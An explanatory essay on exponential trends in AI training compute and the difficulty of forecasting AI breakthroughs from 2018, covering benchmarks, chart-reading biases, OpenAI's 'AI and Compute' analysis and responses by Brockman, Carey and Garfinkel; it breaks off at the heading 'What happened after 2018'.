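# Exponential trends and the timing of AI breakthroughs: why 2018 was hard to read

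## Machine learning in 2018 and two kinds of forecast

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period of time. The computing power behind the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems grew exponentially during the 2010s, and OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, measured a doubling about every 3.4 months. A breakthrough is a datable result that makes possible something existing methods could not do, such as a program that beats the best human players of the board game Go. In 2018, researchers and investors could project the growth curve with some confidence, but they could not use it to predict what the next breakthrough would be or when it would come.

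Much of what they were trying to forecast has since happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI. By late 2026 the best systems had moved from competition problems to open research problems in mathematics and could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

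### Networks, training and loss

Nearly all the systems that matter here are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before it and passes the result on. Every connection between two units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does with its input.

Training is the process that sets the weights. In rough outline, a program training a network to label photographs feeds in a photograph, compares the network's output with the correct label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. It repeats this with millions of photographs. No engineer decides what any particular unit should respond to. After training, the first layers of an image network typically respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers to combinations of these, such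 as faces.

"Less wrong" needs a number, and that number is the loss: a continuous measure of a model's prediction error, where lower is better. It is easiest to see in a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the word that actually came next had probability *p*, the loss on that word is −log *p*, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its *n* words:

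*L* = −(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when a model gives the right word a probability of one half, 3.0 when it gives one in twenty, and zero when it gives full certainty. In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues reported a "perplexity" of 18.4 for OpenAI's first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the loss, in this case about 2.9. A perplexity of 18.4 means that the model's predictions were on average about as uncertain as an even choice among 18 options for the next piece of text. Its vocabulary held roughly 40,000 pieces, so an untrained network, which would give every piece about the same probability, would have had a loss of about 10.6.

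Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model. It grows with the number of weights, because each example then takes more calculations, and with the number of examples. A common unit is the petaflop/s-day, the number of calculations done in one day at a million billion operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, or more than a million petaflop/s-days, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

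Few people outside the field care how well a network predicts the next word; they want to know whether it can answer a question or spot a tumour. To measure such abilities, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed tests for scoring and comparing AI systems. A benchmark score can mislead, even though it looks easier to interpret than a loss. *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (Ruder, 2018) describes an example. One popular test of the time presented pairs of sentences, and the system had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The people who wrote the sentences had habits, such as using a negation to make a contradiction. A model given only the second sentence could therefore get about 67% of the answers right, about twice what blind guessing would give, without comparing the two sentences at all.

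### What worked and what did not

In December, *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the state of the field. Image recognition was the great success. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate of the best systems had fallen from 28% in 2010 to under 3% in 2016, below the human rate of about 5%. The time a well-equipped team needed to train a network to high accuracy on ImageNet had also fallen, from about an hour in June 2017 to less than four minutes by November 2018.

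Speech recognition had come nearly as far. In 2017, Microsoft and IBM both got close to human accuracy on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. Shoham and colleagues added four results from 2018 to their list of human-level milestones, including a Microsoft system that translated Chinese news into English as well as people do and a Google system that graded prostate cancer samples with 70% accuracy, against 61% for general pathologists. The list also includes a near miss by OpenAI. Its team of five networks played 180 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 against itself every day, beat amateur teams under restricted rules, and then lost to professionals.

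The same authors warned readers not to overinterpret these milestones, because each task was narrow and success at one implied nothing about the others. The results on language support their warning.

In 2016 Amazon launched the Alexa Prize, a contest in which university teams built "socialbots", programs that chat aloud with members of the public on any topic. The goal was a coherent, engaging conversation of 20 minutes with a rating of at least 4 out of 5. Khatri, Pan and colleagues, who worked on the contest at Amazon, called the underlying problem "still far from being solved" in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). The median conversation with an ordinary user lasted 2 minutes 18 seconds. According to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), the 2018 winner averaged 9 minutes 59 seconds and a rating of 3.1 in the finals, where judges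 decided when a conversation was no longer worth continuing. The previous year's winner had averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds and 3.17.

The two finals are not strictly comparable because more judges took part in 2018, but it is hard to find any progress in those numbers. Among ordinary users, however, the median conversation had become 92% longer since the start of the 2018 contest. Anybody could have found a steep trend in conversational AI or no trend, depending on which of Amazon's figures they picked.

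Results in reading comprehension were similar. On SQuAD, a Stanford University benchmark with more than 100,000 questions, the system had to highlight the answer to each question in a paragraph, and some systems had passed the human score for exact matches. But the paragraph always contained an answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions for which the paragraph contained no answer, only something that looked like one. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The new question is what the treaty was called, and the right response is to abstain.

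The best system tested had scored 85.8 on the old test, on a 100-point scale that gives credit for partly correct answers. The same design, trained and tested on the new one, scored 66.3. People scored 89.5 on the new test, and a program that abstained every time would have scored 48.9. The gap between the system and people was about five points on the old test and about 23 on the new one.

School science was harder still. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions for American pupils in grades 3 to 9, came out in April 2018. One question describes two children rolling objects down a ramp and asks what they should do to be able to repeat the investigation. The correct answer is to write down what they did. By November the best score on the hard questions had risen from 27% to 42%, while guessing would get about 25%. By 2025 leading systems scored over 80% on a graduate-level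 science test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fluent conversation in many languages among the things that most experts agree AI can do.

The family of models that closed most of this distance had only just appeared. Until 2018, developers usually gave a language system a ready-made table of word meanings as its first layer and trained the rest from scratch for each task. ELMo, ULMFiT and OpenAI's GPT changed this within a few months of each other, and Google's BERT followed in October. Their developers first trained a whole network to predict words in a large body of ordinary text, then applied it to a particular task. Ruder uses the unfinished sentence "The service was poor, but the food was" to explain why predicting words might teach a model so much. To predict "delicious", a model needs some representation of what people say about food and of what "but" does to a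 sentence.

Radford and colleagues trained GPT on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it briefly for each task, and beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 benchmarks. On one small test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT scored 56%, below the 61.7% of an older design. Scores rose quickly on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks released in May 2018. By October, the best systems had closed roughly half the gap between the first published score and an estimated human level of about 90.

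In 2018, a well-placed observer could be right about a method's next twelve months and still misjudge where it would end up. Ruder wrote in an essay that year that practitioners would very likely be downloading pretrained language models routinely within a year, and they were. He also wrote that most common-sense knowledge is difficult to learn from text alone. That claim has held up less well, since much larger models trained on text later acquired a good deal of this knowledge.

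### The three dates of a breakthrough

A breakthrough usually has at least three dates: the discovery, when somebody works out the method; the demonstration, when somebody shows what the method can do; and public recognition, when people outside the field notice.

The Transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, is a convenient example. It lets a model give more weight to the parts of a text that matter most for the word it is processing, and its first successes were in translation. In 2020 OpenAI showed with GPT-3, a Transformer far larger than the GPT of 2018, that a single model could attempt a wide range of language tasks from a few written examples, with no further training. Specialists paid attention, but most other people did not until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a related model with a chat interface.

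The first and last of these dates are five years apart. Suppose someone in 2016 had forecast a breakthrough in machine language for 2020. The forecast would be three years late if judged by the date of discovery, exactly right by the date of demonstration, and two years early by the date of public recognition. Arguments about whether a prediction came true are often about which of these dates counts.

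A discovery may also not look like one at the time. Researchers first proposed pretraining a language model in 2015, but as Ruder points out, it remained unclear until the results of 2018 whether one such model would be useful for many tasks. *10 Exciting Ideas of 2018 in NLP* (2018) then described pretrained language models as probably the year's most significant trend in natural language processing. Nobody in 2015 could have dated the discovery, because its importance was not yet known.

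### How high, and when

There were two kinds of forecast about AI in 2018. One predicted the level of a quantity, such as training compute or a benchmark score, on a given date. The other predicted the date of a particular event.

A parent who marks a child's height on a door frame can predict next year's height fairly well. If a seven-year-old has grown six centimetres in each of the last three years, six more by the next birthday is a good guess and will seldom be far off. But even careful height measurements won't predict the date when the child will first ride a bicycle without help. Height matters because the child's feet must reach the pedals, but so do balance, nerve, dry weekends and having a bicycle at home.

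The pencil marks do let us date some events. If the child needs to be 130 centimetres tall to reach a certain shelf, we can predict the date from when the line crosses 130. Even then the date is less certain than it looks, because its error is the error in height divided by the rate of growth. At six centimetres a year, an error of one centimetre shifts the date by two months. This method works only because reaching the shelf depends almost entirely on height, and because somebody has measured how high the shelf is.

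Neither condition held for fluent conversation in 2018. Nobody knew how much training compute it would take, or whether compute was the main thing lacking. When the Alexa Prize finalists met in Seattle that November, the network design that would eventually solve their problem had been published for more than a year. But nobody had yet trained a language model of that design at anywhere near the scale it turned out to need.

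## Why the early part of an exponential curve looks flat

Training compute had been doubling for years by the time the Alexa Prize finalists met in November 2018. On a chart with a linear scale, the line would have stayed near the bottom for most of the chart's width and then risen steeply at the right. A little algebra shows that the growth had no sudden take-off, but the line's shape is easy to misread as years of nothing followed by one.

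### A curve with no flat part

A quantity that starts at 1 and grows exponentially follows the formula

*y* = 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *t* is the time since the start and *d* is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. After one doubling time *y* is 2, after two it is 4, and after ten it is 1,024. Now look at the same curve some interval *s* later:

2^((*t* + *s*)/*d*) = 2^(*s*/*d*) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

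The right-hand side is the original curve multiplied by a fixed number, so shifting the curve in time is the same as stretching it vertically. Mathematicians call this property self-similarity. Every section of the curve is a vertically scaled copy of every other section of the same length. If the first five years were really flat, the last five would be flat too, and if the curve had a distinct bend in one year, it would have one in every year.

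The early part of an exponential curve looks flat on a linear chart, where equal distances represent equal amounts. The chart has to be tall enough to show the final value, which is far larger than nearly all the values before it. For example, a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months goes through 18 doublings in just over five years, growing from 1 to 262,144.

| Doublings completed | Distance across the chart | Value | Share of final height |
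|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.0004% |
| 9 | 50% | 512 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 67% | 4,096 | 1.6% |
| 14 | 78% | 16,384 | 6% |
| 16 | 89% | 65,536 | 25% |
| 17 | 94% | 131,072 | 50% |
| 18 | 100% | 262,144 | 100% |

Halfway across the chart, the curve has reached 1/512 of its final height. If the chart is 20 centimetres tall, that is 0.4 millimetres, about the thickness of the line itself. Yet the quantity has already grown 512-fold, the same factor by which it will grow in the second half.

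The apparent bend also has a definite position. A natural place to put it is where the curve is as steep as the chart's diagonal, since to the left of that point the line runs mostly sideways and to the right it runs mostly upwards. Suppose the chart covers *n* doublings, and let *x* be the distance across and *h* the height, both as fractions of the whole chart. Then *h* = 2^(*n*(*x* − 1)), and the slope at any point is *n* × ln 2 × *h*, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The diagonal has a slope of 1. The two slopes match when *h* = 1/(*n* ln 2), which happens at

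*x* = 1 − log₂(*n* ln 2)/*n*

On a curve that covers 18 doublings, the bend falls about 80% of the way across, at 8% of the final height. On a curve that covers 10 doublings, it falls about 72% of the way across.

The formula doesn't depend on the calendar year, so anyone who plots the latest 18 doublings will find the bend about 3.6 doublings before the end. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, that is always about a year ago. Someone who concludes from such a chart that growth took off last year would have concluded the same thing a year earlier about the year before.

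### Lipson's three charts

In a July 2018 article, Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, showed the growth of computing power per dollar on three charts: one with a logarithmic scale, one with a linear scale ending in 2018, and one with a linear scale ending in 2028. He claimed that each kind of chart misleads.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. This makes it the right scale for checking whether growth is exponential, because a change in the doubling time changes the slope. But the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 131,072 to 262,144, so a reader can easily conclude that each year added about as much as the last. In absolute terms, the final doubling added more computing power than all the earlier doublings combined. If a task needs a fixed amount of computing, 17 doublings may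 therefore be too few and 18 enough.

The two linear charts fail in a different way, because where the curve seems to bend depends mainly on the year the chart ends. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years (an illustration, not Lipson's figure), a chart of 18 doublings that ends in 2018 starts in 1982 and seems to bend around 2011. The year 2018 is at the top of a steep rise, while 2008 is at 3% of the chart's height and looks flat. If a chart of the same width ends in 2028 instead, the bend moves to around 2021, and 2018 is now at 3% of the height and looks flat too. If the longer chart also starts in 1982, the bend is still around 2020.

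A reader in 2018 could have concluded from the same data either that the explosion was under way or that it had not begun, but neither conclusion follows. The chart to 2028 is also weaker evidence because its last ten years were a projection, so 2018 looks flat on it only if growth continues as projected.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the curve of technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true at every point on an exponential curve. If today's value fills the chart, the value ten doublings ago was about a thousandth of that height, and the value ten doublings from now would need a chart about a thousand times as tall.

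But Lipson plotted calculations per dollar, while Altman was talking about technological progress as a whole, which has no unit of measurement. Altman's supporting example is also a comparison of impressions. He asks readers to remember 2020 and compare how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded then with how the five years actually felt. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks.) If those years felt uneventful, one reason may be that people get used to things quickly, as Altman says elsewhere in the essay. This can make past progress look flat even when it was not exponential.

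### How people misjudge exponential growth

The early part of the curve looks flat because of the algebra. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments to test whether this misleads people.

In the best-known study, *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a made-up pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked for an intuitive estimate of the index five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the series gives roughly 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants gave less than half of that.

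Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) described the pattern in these errors with a simple model in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the true series multiplies by *e*^*b* at each step, where *e* is about 2.718, people continue it as though it multiplied by *α* × *e*^(*βb*), with *α* close to 1 and *β* typically below 0.2. In the pollution series *b* is 1, so someone with a *β* of 0.2 would multiply by 1.22 at each step and arrive at about 400 instead of 22,000. In this model, people recognize that the series multiplies but use far too small a multiplier, so the doubling time they assume is typically at least five times too long.

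A longer series did not help, as the title of the 1978 paper reports, but inverting the series did. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people made much smaller errors with decreasing series, and that about a quarter of them met the statistical norm when given numbers rather than graphs. Lipson's quantity is easy to invert in this way, because when computing power per dollar doubles, the price per calculation halves.

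Economists have looked for the same error in household finances. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines exponential growth bias as the tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them by intuition. Its evidence comes from a quiz in a 1983 national survey of American households, which Stango and Zinman's earlier working paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, describes in detail. The interviewer asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture and paying for it in 12 monthly instalments, then asked how much they would pay in total and what interest rate those payments implied.

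The most common total was $1,200, which implies a true annual rate of about 35%. The rate is higher than 20% because the buyer repays the debt monthly and on average owes little more than half of the $1,000. Over 99% of the errors were underestimates. Even compared with the naive calculation that gives 20%, 3,066 people answered too low and only 240 too high. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after adjusting for income, education and many other factors.

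This is weaker evidence about curves than it may seem. Many people may have repeated a familiar number, since the interest rates they gave were close to what credit cards charged at the time. Almost all the variation in the size of the error came from the totals. The survey does show that people make the mistake outside the laboratory and that it correlates with real financial behaviour, but the correlation cannot establish which causes which.

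### Linear and logarithmic charts in the pandemic

Prompted by the Covid-19 pandemic, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) tested how the charts themselves affect predictions. Their study, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, is nearly an experimental version of Lipson's article. In April 2020 they showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000, and average growth ranged from 31% to 38% a day. Each volunteer judged 20 charts, half with a linear axis and half with a logarithmic one. Within each half, the axis went up either to 1,000, which suited the data so far, or to 10,000, as it might if the chart also had to fit a more advanced outbreak elsewhere.

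People underestimated most when the axis was linear and went up to 10,000. Lipson's chart to 2028 similarly squashes the present into the bottom. The taller axis had an effect mainly at the three faster growth rates. On logarithmic charts, the height of the axis made no difference, and at 31% a day the estimates were close to correct.

Another experiment from the same spring favored the linear chart over the logarithmic one. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, showed 2,000 US residents the country's Covid-19 deaths, half of them on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also forecast the following week's total less accurately, predicting 71,250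 deaths against the linear group's 63,429, when the actual figure was 54,256. Both groups guessed too high, which shows that people do not underestimate every rising curve. The logarithmic group was also less worried, even though it expected more deaths.

The two results are compatible if the charts suit different tasks. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested this on 95 students in Lithuania, using invented case numbers for three countries. When asked to read a value off the chart, 86% of students succeeded with the linear scale and 42% with the logarithmic one. Many of those who misread the logarithmic chart took the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to be 500, when it is about 300.

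The students then had to say whether Czech cases were more likely to grow as Spain's had or as Finland's had. With the logarithmic scale, 96% answered correctly, compared with 60% with the linear scale. On the linear chart, the early Czech curve lies low, next to Finland's, and the other 40% mistook the early days of a large outbreak for a small one. Of all these experiments, this question is the most similar to the situation of someone in 2018 looking at a low line and trying to predict how it would grow.

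Before a short lesson on reading the charts, computer science students did no better than foreign language students. None of these studies tested AI researchers on AI data, so it is uncertain how far the results carry over, but a technical education evidently does not guarantee immunity. Knowing about the bias does not guarantee it either. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment in which 83% of the participants who had to estimate future cases from a daily growth rate expected other people to underestimate them, but then showed the bias themselves.

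*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that its 521 participants consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data points were scattered around the trend, and underestimated it less when the curve was free of noise. Measurements of AI progress are quite noisy.

Two remedies have been measured, and both make people do the multiplication. One is to state a doubling time instead of a growth rate. Growth of 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days, and at that rate about 1,000 cases become about a million in 30 days. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found that the median estimate was 15,000 among people given the growth rate and 256,000 among people given the doubling time. The share who underestimated fell from 90% to 67%. Even with the doubling time, the median estimate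 was only about a quarter of the correct figure. OpenAI happened to use the better format when it reported a doubling every 3.4 months, which is the same as growth by a factor of about 11.5 a year.

The other remedy is to estimate growth one step at a time. In a March 2020 study reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) told Americans the current number of infections and that it was doubling every three days. One group guessed the number 15 days ahead directly. The other first guessed four intermediate values, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. The second group's final guesses were 173% higher, though both groups had the same information.

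### Hidden growth, blunt tests and real standstills

A line can also be flat for reasons unrelated to how it was drawn. When someone in 2018 called progress in some part of AI "flat", they could have meant any of three situations, which a reader can tell apart by checking the numbers behind the line.

Dividing each value by the one before it shows whether a line that looks flat is actually growing. In the first half of the 18-doubling chart, every such ratio is 2, even though the line appears to lie on the axis. On a logarithmic scale, this growth is visible as a straight, rising line.

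With a test that cannot register the growth, the numbers themselves stand still, and no choice of axis will bring the growth out. The hard questions of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge are a possible case, since the best score at the test's release was barely above guessing. Systems that differed a good deal in what they had learned could have got nearly the same mark, because scores on some tests stay near the bottom until a system is quite capable. What helps here is a second, finer measure of the same systems. The loss is the usual choice for language models. If the loss keeps falling while the score stays put, the test is too blunt. (A falling loss does not guarantee that the ability in question will follow.)

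In a real standstill, the ratios are close to 1, a logarithmic chart is as flat as a linear one, and the finer measures have also stopped moving. Exponential trends in technology do slow down and end, but one flat series is poor evidence that this has happened. The Alexa Prize finals alone suggested a standstill, while ordinary users' conversations were getting much longer. Either the finals were too small and variable to register an improvement, or the users were responding to something the judges did not value. Finding out which would have required a third measurement, such as having the same judges rate both years' systems.

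A believer in exponential progress can explain away any disappointment by saying that the early part of the curve always looks flat. This is a fair objection when the claim is used loosely.

Used strictly, the claim that an exponential trend "only looks flat" early on is easy to refute if it is false, because the doubling time is the same throughout. A quantity with a doubling time of 3.4 months must double in the first 3.4 months, and after a year it must be about 11.5 times as large. If someone measures it after a year and finds it unchanged, the claim is false for that year, however the chart looks. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore give a quantity, a doubling time and a set of past measurements with steady ratios.

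They also need enough measurements. Over a single doubling, an exponential curve and a straight line with the same end points are never more than about 6% apart, and ordinary noise hides a gap of that size. Over three doublings, the line rises more than 50% above the curve at one point, so the two are hard to confuse. The 92% rise in the length of those users' conversations is just short of one doubling, so it fits an exponential trend and a linear one about equally well.

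In the spring of 2020, German experts and politicians warned that COVID-19 was spreading exponentially, and one well-known mathematician explained that people notice nothing at first with such growth. *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* (2021) later compared this claim with the daily numbers of people falling ill before the lockdown. A straight line accounted for about 96% of the variation in those numbers, compared with about 42% for an exponential model. The epidemic was still accelerating, because the total grows with the square of time when the daily count rises along a straight line. But the growth was not exponential, and a simple plot of the daily figures would have raised doubts about the experts' claim.

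By this standard, the phrase was a fair description of training compute in 2018, because OpenAI had measured it and found steep growth. For fluent conversation, it was only a guess. Nobody had a scale on which conversational ability had been doubling, so nobody could check whether a low score was an early point on an exponential curve.

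## The 2018 trend line: computing power used to train AI

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured training compute in *AI and compute*, a short analysis that OpenAI published on 16 May 2018. They held that AI progress depends on algorithms, data and compute, and that only compute was easy to count. They chose training compute, rather than chip speed or data centre capacity, because they thought it was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

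The chart shows 15 systems from 2012 to 2017. It includes only systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough published detail to estimate that compute. The trend line therefore describes the big projects of the period, and most research groups used far less compute.

### How OpenAI estimated the compute

Developers rarely reported how many calculations a training run had taken. Where a paper described the network fully, Amodei and Hernandez counted them. ResNet, a Microsoft image network from 2015, needs about 11.4 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one photograph, and each step is two operations. Training takes about three times as many calculations as just producing an output, because the program must also work out how to shift each weight. The network went through 1.2 million photographs 128 times:

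11.4 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 128 ≈ 10¹⁹ operations ≈ 0.12 petaflop/s-days

Where a paper left out these details, they worked from the hardware. AlexNet, the University of Toronto network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, trained for between five and six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Each had a top speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s, and OpenAI assumed from its own experience that a training run uses about a third of the top speed:

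2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

Amodei and Hernandez could also count the operations for AlexNet directly, which gave 0.0054. The two methods usually agreed about this well. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size is barely visible on a chart that covers 18 doublings.

The data point for Google's neural translation system is much less certain. Hardware details were available for a research version, but the production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it took between 10 and 100 times as much compute. "AI and Compute" multiplies the research version's figure by 32, roughly the geometric mean of that range.

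The table lists seven of the 15 systems. The figure for AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, comes from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). The dates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps a database of AI models.

| System | Task | Published | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Labelling photographs | September 2012 | 0.006 |
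| DQN | Playing Atari video games | December 2013 | 0.00003 |
| VGG | Labelling photographs | September 2014 | 0.1 |
| ResNet | Labelling photographs | December 2015 | 0.12 |
| Google's neural translation | Translation | September 2016 | 79 |
| Xception | Labelling photographs | October 2016 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Playing Go | October 2017 | 1,860 |

### Eighteen doublings in five years

AlphaGo Zero used a little over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 18.2 doublings (log₂ 300,000). The two systems came out 60.6 months apart, which gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months comes from a line fitted through all 15 points, so the headline figures are consistent. Over the same period, Moore's law, the rule of thumb that hardware performance doubles about every two years, would have given only a sevenfold rise.

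Early accounts give the doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves OpenAI's original wording, which gave 3.5 months in the text and 3.43 in the chart caption. OpenAI later changed the text to 3.4 and replaced an 18-month version of Moore's law with the two-year version. Accounts that compare the 300,000-fold rise with a 12-fold one use the 18-month version. Neither change matters much. A doubling every 3.5 months means 10.8-fold growth a year instead of 11.5-fold.

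The choice of systems matters more. If the chart had stopped at Google's translation system in September 2016, the doubling time since AlexNet would have been 3.5 months, almost the same. But that result depends on the multiplier of 32. A multiplier of 10 would give 4.0 months, and a multiplier of 100 would give 3.1.

Faster chips explain only part of the growth. According to OpenAI, most large results used one to eight GPUs between 2012 and 2014, and 10 to 100 between 2014 and 2016. After that, specialized chips and new training methods let developers spread a single run over many more chips. OpenAI attributed the trend mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. This makes the trend line risky to extend, because spending that grows nearly tenfold a year soon exceeds what developers are willing to pay.

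Amodei and Hernandez estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. They concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. They also wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long the trend would last, or what would happen while it did.

### Brockman's argument in Congress

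Six weeks later, on 26 June 2018, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman presented the trend to the US House of Representatives. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he argued that two of the three constraints on AI, data and compute, were becoming less important. New systems could learn from ordinary unlabelled text or generate their own examples by simulation. Compute was doubling every 3.5 months, and OpenAI knew of more than 45 start-ups building new AI hardware. He expected the trend to continue, with substantial increases every year for at least five years. He wrote that nobody knew whether that would be enough for AGI, and that it seemed "unwise to be too confident in either direction".

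Brockman told the committee that the 300,000-fold rise had taken six years. The chart covers just over five years. At the doubling time he gave, six years would have produced a rise of about 1.6 million-fold.

Daniel Lipinski, a congressman from Illinois, asked why Brockman thought AGI could come sooner than the Government Accountability Office did. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Brockman answered that fast growth in compute meant nobody could rule out AGI being close, but did not show that it was. He said "we're in a fog" as long as the growth lasted. Timothy Persons, the office's chief scientist, replied that many experts were mildly sceptical. One of his reasons was that human intelligence is hard to imitate when nobody has properly defined or understood it.

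Brockman's conclusion is modest and follows from the trend. If nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, the chance of reaching that amount within five years depends on how much compute grows in that time. Under the 18-month version of Moore's law, it grows by a factor of 10. If it doubles every 3.5 months, it grows by a factor of about 145,000, which makes it much harder to be sure that it will fall short. The trend doesn't address Persons's point, however, that compute might not be the main thing missing.

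The measurement seems to have changed Brockman's own view. In 2016, Brockman had testified that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, as Altman later recalled before the Senate.

### Carey's cost ceilings

Ryan Carey replied in July 2018 with a calculation of when the trend would become too expensive to continue. The answer depends on how fast the cost of the largest experiment was rising, what that experiment cost in 2018, and the most anyone could spend on one.

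The cost of the largest experiments rises more slowly than the compute they use because computing gets cheaper. At a doubling every 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of a calculation had been falling tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but only every 12 years on recent evidence. From these rates, Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

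Carey chose $10 million as the starting cost for two reasons. First, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had put the hardware behind AlphaGo Zero at up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. Second, the final training run would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices, but perhaps a tenth of that for Google itself. Adding the earlier trial runs brought the total to roughly $3 million to $10 million.

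The ceiling for a private company was $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on all their research and development in a year. For the US government it was $200 billion, or 1% of the country's annual output, comparable to the peak of the Manhattan Project. The rest is division:

years left = log₁₀(ceiling ÷ starting cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a 2,000-fold rise, or 3.3 tenfold steps, which takes 3.7 to 4.6 years. Reaching $200 billion takes one more tenfold step, for a total of 4.9 to 6.0 years. If specialized chips made computing 1,000 times cheaper on top of the usual improvement, the trend could last another three or four years. Carey used this reasoning to arrive at a range of 3.5 to 10 years.

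Carey's footnotes make a small error by treating 0.97 years per tenfold rise in compute as 0.97 tenfold rises per year. The correct rate is 1.03 rises per year, so cost grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Private companies would then reach their spending limit in 3.5 to 4.2 years, and the US government in 4.5 to 5.5. The correction slightly strengthens Carey's case against Brockman, whose five more years of growth would have exceeded what private companies could spend and brought even the US government close to its limit.

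Carey called these figures upper bounds because they mark when growth would become unaffordable, and the trend could end earlier if AI research turned out to be less useful than people hoped.

### Garfinkel's reinterpretation

Most readers took OpenAI's chart as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post he revised in February 2019, that it could just as easily be a reason to expect it later. The chart didn't change how much progress AI had already made. If compute had grown much faster than people thought, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought.

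Suppose the best score on a hypothetical benchmark rose by 36 points between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Someone who believed that compute had grown 12-fold over that period, or 3.6 doublings, would attribute 10 points to each doubling. After reading OpenAI's analysis, the same person would have to spread the 36 points over 18 doublings, or two points each. Because such fast growth is also harder to sustain, Garfinkel expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a point where people would be underwhelmed by how far AI had come.

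He supported this by comparing AI with other fields. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research but keep discovering new drugs at the same rate, people treat this as bad news. Those who see rising inputs as good news in AI need to explain why AI is different.

Garfinkel gave one possible explanation in a footnote. If somebody could work out how much compute a very capable system needs without relying on past returns, for instance from the estimates for the human brain that Carey had compared with the trend, then faster growth would bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make every step of such an argument convincing. His disagreement with the optimists is therefore mostly about whether the required amount is known. If it isn't, faster growth raises the estimate of how much compute will be available but lowers the estimate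 of how much progress a given amount produces, and the two changes partly cancel.

### What happened after 2018

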